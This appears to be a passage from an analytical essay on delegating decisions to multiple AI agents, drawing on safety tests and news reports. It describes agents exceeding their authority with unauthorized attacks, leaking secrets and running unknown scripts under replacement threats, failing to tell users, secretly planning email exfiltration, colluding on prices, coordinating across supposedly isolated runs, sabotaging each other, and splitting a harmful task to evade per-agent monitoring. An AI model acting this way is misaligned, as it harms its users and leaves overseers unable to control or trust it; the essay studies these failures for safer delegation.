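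The UK's AI Security Institute measured such behaviour in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, using simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. In some runs it did so even though its instructions prohibited anything not listed. Sometimes it recognized that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless.

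These figures show that a clear instruction is not enough to confine an agent to its share of the decision. They don't show how often the model would exceed its authority in ordinary work, because the institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and the model may have realized that the targets were simulated.

Other agents can make the problem worse. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio in which nine coding agents had to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret key. Another 24 agents on a forum had the solution, but they asked for the key and wanted newcomers to run an unknown script first. Over 181 trials, the coding agents gave away the key 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums.

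The researchers also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those not threatened. Such a threat is a crude incentive contract, and it made the agents less obedient.

The models differed a great deal, and GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request from the forum in 50 trials. All 43 agents that had handed over the key to join the forum admitted it when the researchers asked them directly, though only 8 had told their users without prompting. A principal should therefore ask her subagents what they changed outside their own share, as well as checking the files herself.

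News reports from later in 2026 suggest that such incidents are not isolated. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it lost control of agents at least 80 times in internal tests and made only 27 of the cases public (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos*, 2026). We can't calculate a rate from these counts without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

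This behaviour can be hard to train away, because training meant to stop outsiders from taking control of an agent may lead the agent itself to plan unauthorized actions. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this came from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

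Tight permissions are the more reliable solution, at least for simple cases. The manager could let the testing subagent read the release notes but not edit them. That subagent could still see what the others had decided, as the theory requires, but could no longer change it.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

The simulations in which a principal almost always succeeds with enough agents assume that the agents' rankings are independent. If she uses several language models that tend to make the same mistakes, adding another helps her less.

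*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set (13% expected by chance) and 60% of the time in the second (33% expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

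Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model rated highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms judged independently. Firms picking the same model explains little of this gap, because 20 random draws from 20 models give about 13 different ones, and 13 independent judges would leave out only about 2% of applicants.

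An applicant whom every model rejects is like a policy on which no agent agrees with the principal. The principal needs only one model that would make the choice she wants. If the models were independent, she would almost always find one, but with the actual models she would often find none.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If the principal knew which model would get each question right, she could reach that figure by delegating instead of voting. The figure overstates what she could achieve, because some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses.

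Giving the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that a model is right, either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four got wrong. When models from both companies shared a wrong answer, they usually kept giving it on repeated attempts. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

Being mistaken about which option serves the principal is different from preferring another outcome, but either will lead a subagent to choose the wrong option. Models' preferences also resemble each other, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between their rankings of question types in *AI Revealed Preferences*.

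A rough calculation shows how much similarity between models could reduce the chance of finding one that agrees with the principal. If each of three models has a 50% chance of agreeing on a given policy, the chance that at least one agrees is 87.5% when the models are independent. It is only about 66% when the strengths of their preferences are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.79. For eight policies, treated as independent of each other, the chance of finding a suitable model for every one falls from 34% to less than 4%. The real figure depends on the decisions, and similarity would do no harm if the models already shared the principal's preferences.

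### Do agents coordinate when nobody tells them to?

Anthropic tested whether agents would work together against others' interests in a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each was supposed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't send messages, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public list.

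The result without messages is more worrying for delegation. A principal can stop her agents from talking, but they still have to see which policy vector is in force, so their decisions can serve as signals, as the public prices did in the pricing game. However, the agents in that game had many rounds to use such signals, and agents have less opportunity to do so if each decides only once.

Agents may even converge when they gain nothing by it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options, with no reward for agreeing. This tendency could help a principal whose departments need to pick the same file format, but it would hurt one whose preferred option survives only if her agents don't act together.

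Agents have also coordinated outside such experiments. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages in July 2026, and about 700 of them jointly attacked another company.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI partly blames its subagent training, which teaches subagents to carry out whatever an orchestrator assigns and seems to have made them defer to other agents as well. A principal wants a subagent to accept assignments from its orchestrator but refuse them from a colleague, and training it to do the first can apparently make it worse at the second. Anderson also reports unsanctioned coordination among Anthropic's models, with copies of Mythos 5 using public code stores to coordinate across tests that were meant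 to be independent.

Agents can also fail by interfering with each other. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. In the theory's terms, all three controlled the same policy and tried to set it to different values, so they kept undoing each other's work.

The agents then went beyond the task by shutting down each other's processes, disabling each other's accounts and disguising their own programs. In most of the runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. A truce was the best result for the people who gave the contradictory instructions. But agents that can negotiate a truce can probably also make deals that leave their principal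 worse off.

### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates failures of control from failures of cooperation in a model where several principals each delegate fully to one agent. Control fails when an agent doesn't do what its own principal wants, and cooperation fails when the agents do poorly together. Either failure can be a problem of alignment, where preferences differ, or of capability, where the agents aren't good enough at getting what they want.

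In a version of their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coast road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the coast road 2, but if both take the same road, congestion lowers that value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one had taken the coast road, they would have averaged 4. Even with perfect control, meaning that each car's preferences exactly match its passenger's, poor cooperation leaves the passengers 1 worse off on average.

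Sourbut and colleagues measure each of the four properties on a scale where 1 is perfect:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, after rescaling both so that only the pattern matters. In the version they use for their experiments, it equals 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of payoffs. Opposite preferences score 0 and unrelated ones about 0.29.
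- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best possible response to the others, as a share of the gap between its worst response and its best.
- Collective alignment is how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about their total welfare.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between their worst equilibrium and their best possible outcome the agents manage to close by cooperating.

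Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. When each agent's preferences are as strong as its principal's, their average loss is at most

M + E + (1 − c)(W − N).

M depends on individual misalignment and is zero if every agent shares its principal's preferences. E is the welfare the agents could lose through individual mistakes. W is the agents' best achievable average welfare, N is their average welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, and c is their collective capability. For the cars, W is 4 and N is 3. If M and E are both zero, the passengers lose at most 1 − c, so they would lose nothing if the cars could cooperate perfectly. Collective alignment separately limits how far the best achievable outcome falls short of giving everyone their favourite.

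Sourbut and colleagues then generated random games, 25 for each setting, and varied one measure at a time. The principals did better as each measure rose, and in small games alignment mattered more than capability. Capability was much harder to estimate from limited data. They needed to observe the agents alone and together to separate individual from collective capability.

The model doesn't cover the manager's case directly, because each principal in it has exactly one agent. Sourbut and colleagues leave other arrangements for later work. One can still represent her as several principals who want the same thing, but this changes what two of the measures mean for her.

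Individual alignment, like the Kendall distance, compares preferences over every outcome, so it poorly predicts how an agent will decide its own share. Better cooperation among agents can also hurt the principal. For example, she would be worse off if the two copies of agent 3 in the six-outcome example moved together from 11 to 00. Collective capability benefits her only if the agents' common interests are close enough to hers.

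Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents may each be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or stop them, without being corrigible as a group. He also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent separately can miss a harmful task divided among several. In 2025, a hacking group used this method to get Claude agents to carry out parts of an espionage campaign, each of which looked harmless on its own. Dividing a decision lets a principal get an outcome that none of her agents would have chosen, whether her aims are good or bad.

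*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI developers should borrow more from economics because their agents have different goals and know things that others don't. It also argues that better training rewards can't be the whole solution, because they haven't stopped models from developing self-preservation goals.

### Do copies act as many agents or as one?

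Because a model can be copied, it is easy to give each policy to a separate agent, which greatly reduces how much each agent has to agree with the principal. More generally, *ALIGN* (2026) proves that a principal who picks among submitted answers can do better by recruiting a larger number of comparable agents, even if the total number of attempts stays the same. The theorem assumes that the agents' interests aren't opposed to hers and that the agents can't see each other's answers.

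Agents can also work separately without losing much efficiency. In the search for security flaws, Anthropic compared the 45 agents that shared a forum with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The forum agents found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the forum agents used about four times as much computation, and roughly half of their finds were in code that the separate agents had not been assigned. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. However, this task was unusually easy to divide because no agent relied on another's work.

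Agents that discuss a decision may not even learn the facts they need from each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents each knew some of the facts relevant to a choice between two options, and the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong one. For most models, groups voted for the right option only 17–36% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts almost always chose it. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose it about 85% of the time. A principal may do better to send each subagent the facts it needs than to rely on the subagents to share them.

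But copies can act as one agent without talking. The two copies of agent 3 stay at 11 only while each treats the other's policy as fixed. Suppose instead that the copy holding A reasons that the other copy faces a similar choice and will reach the same conclusion. It then compares 11 with 00, prefers 00 and changes A. If the other copy reasons the same way, they get 00.

The evidence that models reason like this is mixed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated version, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, even though they could communicate. Agents that expected their copies to mirror them would have had a reason to cooperate. In the pricing game, the agents did act in their common interest.

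Similar behavior is dangerous by itself. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch. If copies respond that similarly to a misleading file, they may all make the same wrong choice at once, and the theorem's guarantee to the principal covers only one change at a time.

Suppose each copy of agent 3 has a 1% chance of making a wrong choice in any round, and a copy that errs alone corrects itself before the other responds. If their errors are independent, both err together once in 10,000 rounds. If the same things mislead both, they err together once in 100 rounds. When both err, they land on 00 and stay there, because it is also a local equilibrium. Over 100 rounds, the principal's chance of losing 11 is 1% if the errors are independent and 63% if they are shared.

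She can reduce this risk by using different models, but they also make many of the same errors. Different instructions may help, though they can also change an agent's goals, and copies with incompatible instructions may work against each other. There isn't yet an agreed measure of how separate two agents are. Some safety methods rely on models being independent, and UK AISI lists defining that independence as an open problem.

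A principal can at least test whether the copies are separate in the way she needs. She could first let each copy decide its own policy while she holds the other policy at her preferred value, then let both decide at the same time without contact, and finally let them communicate. If 11 holds only in the first test, the copies are too alike for her purposes. If it holds in the first two but not the third, she should keep them from communicating.
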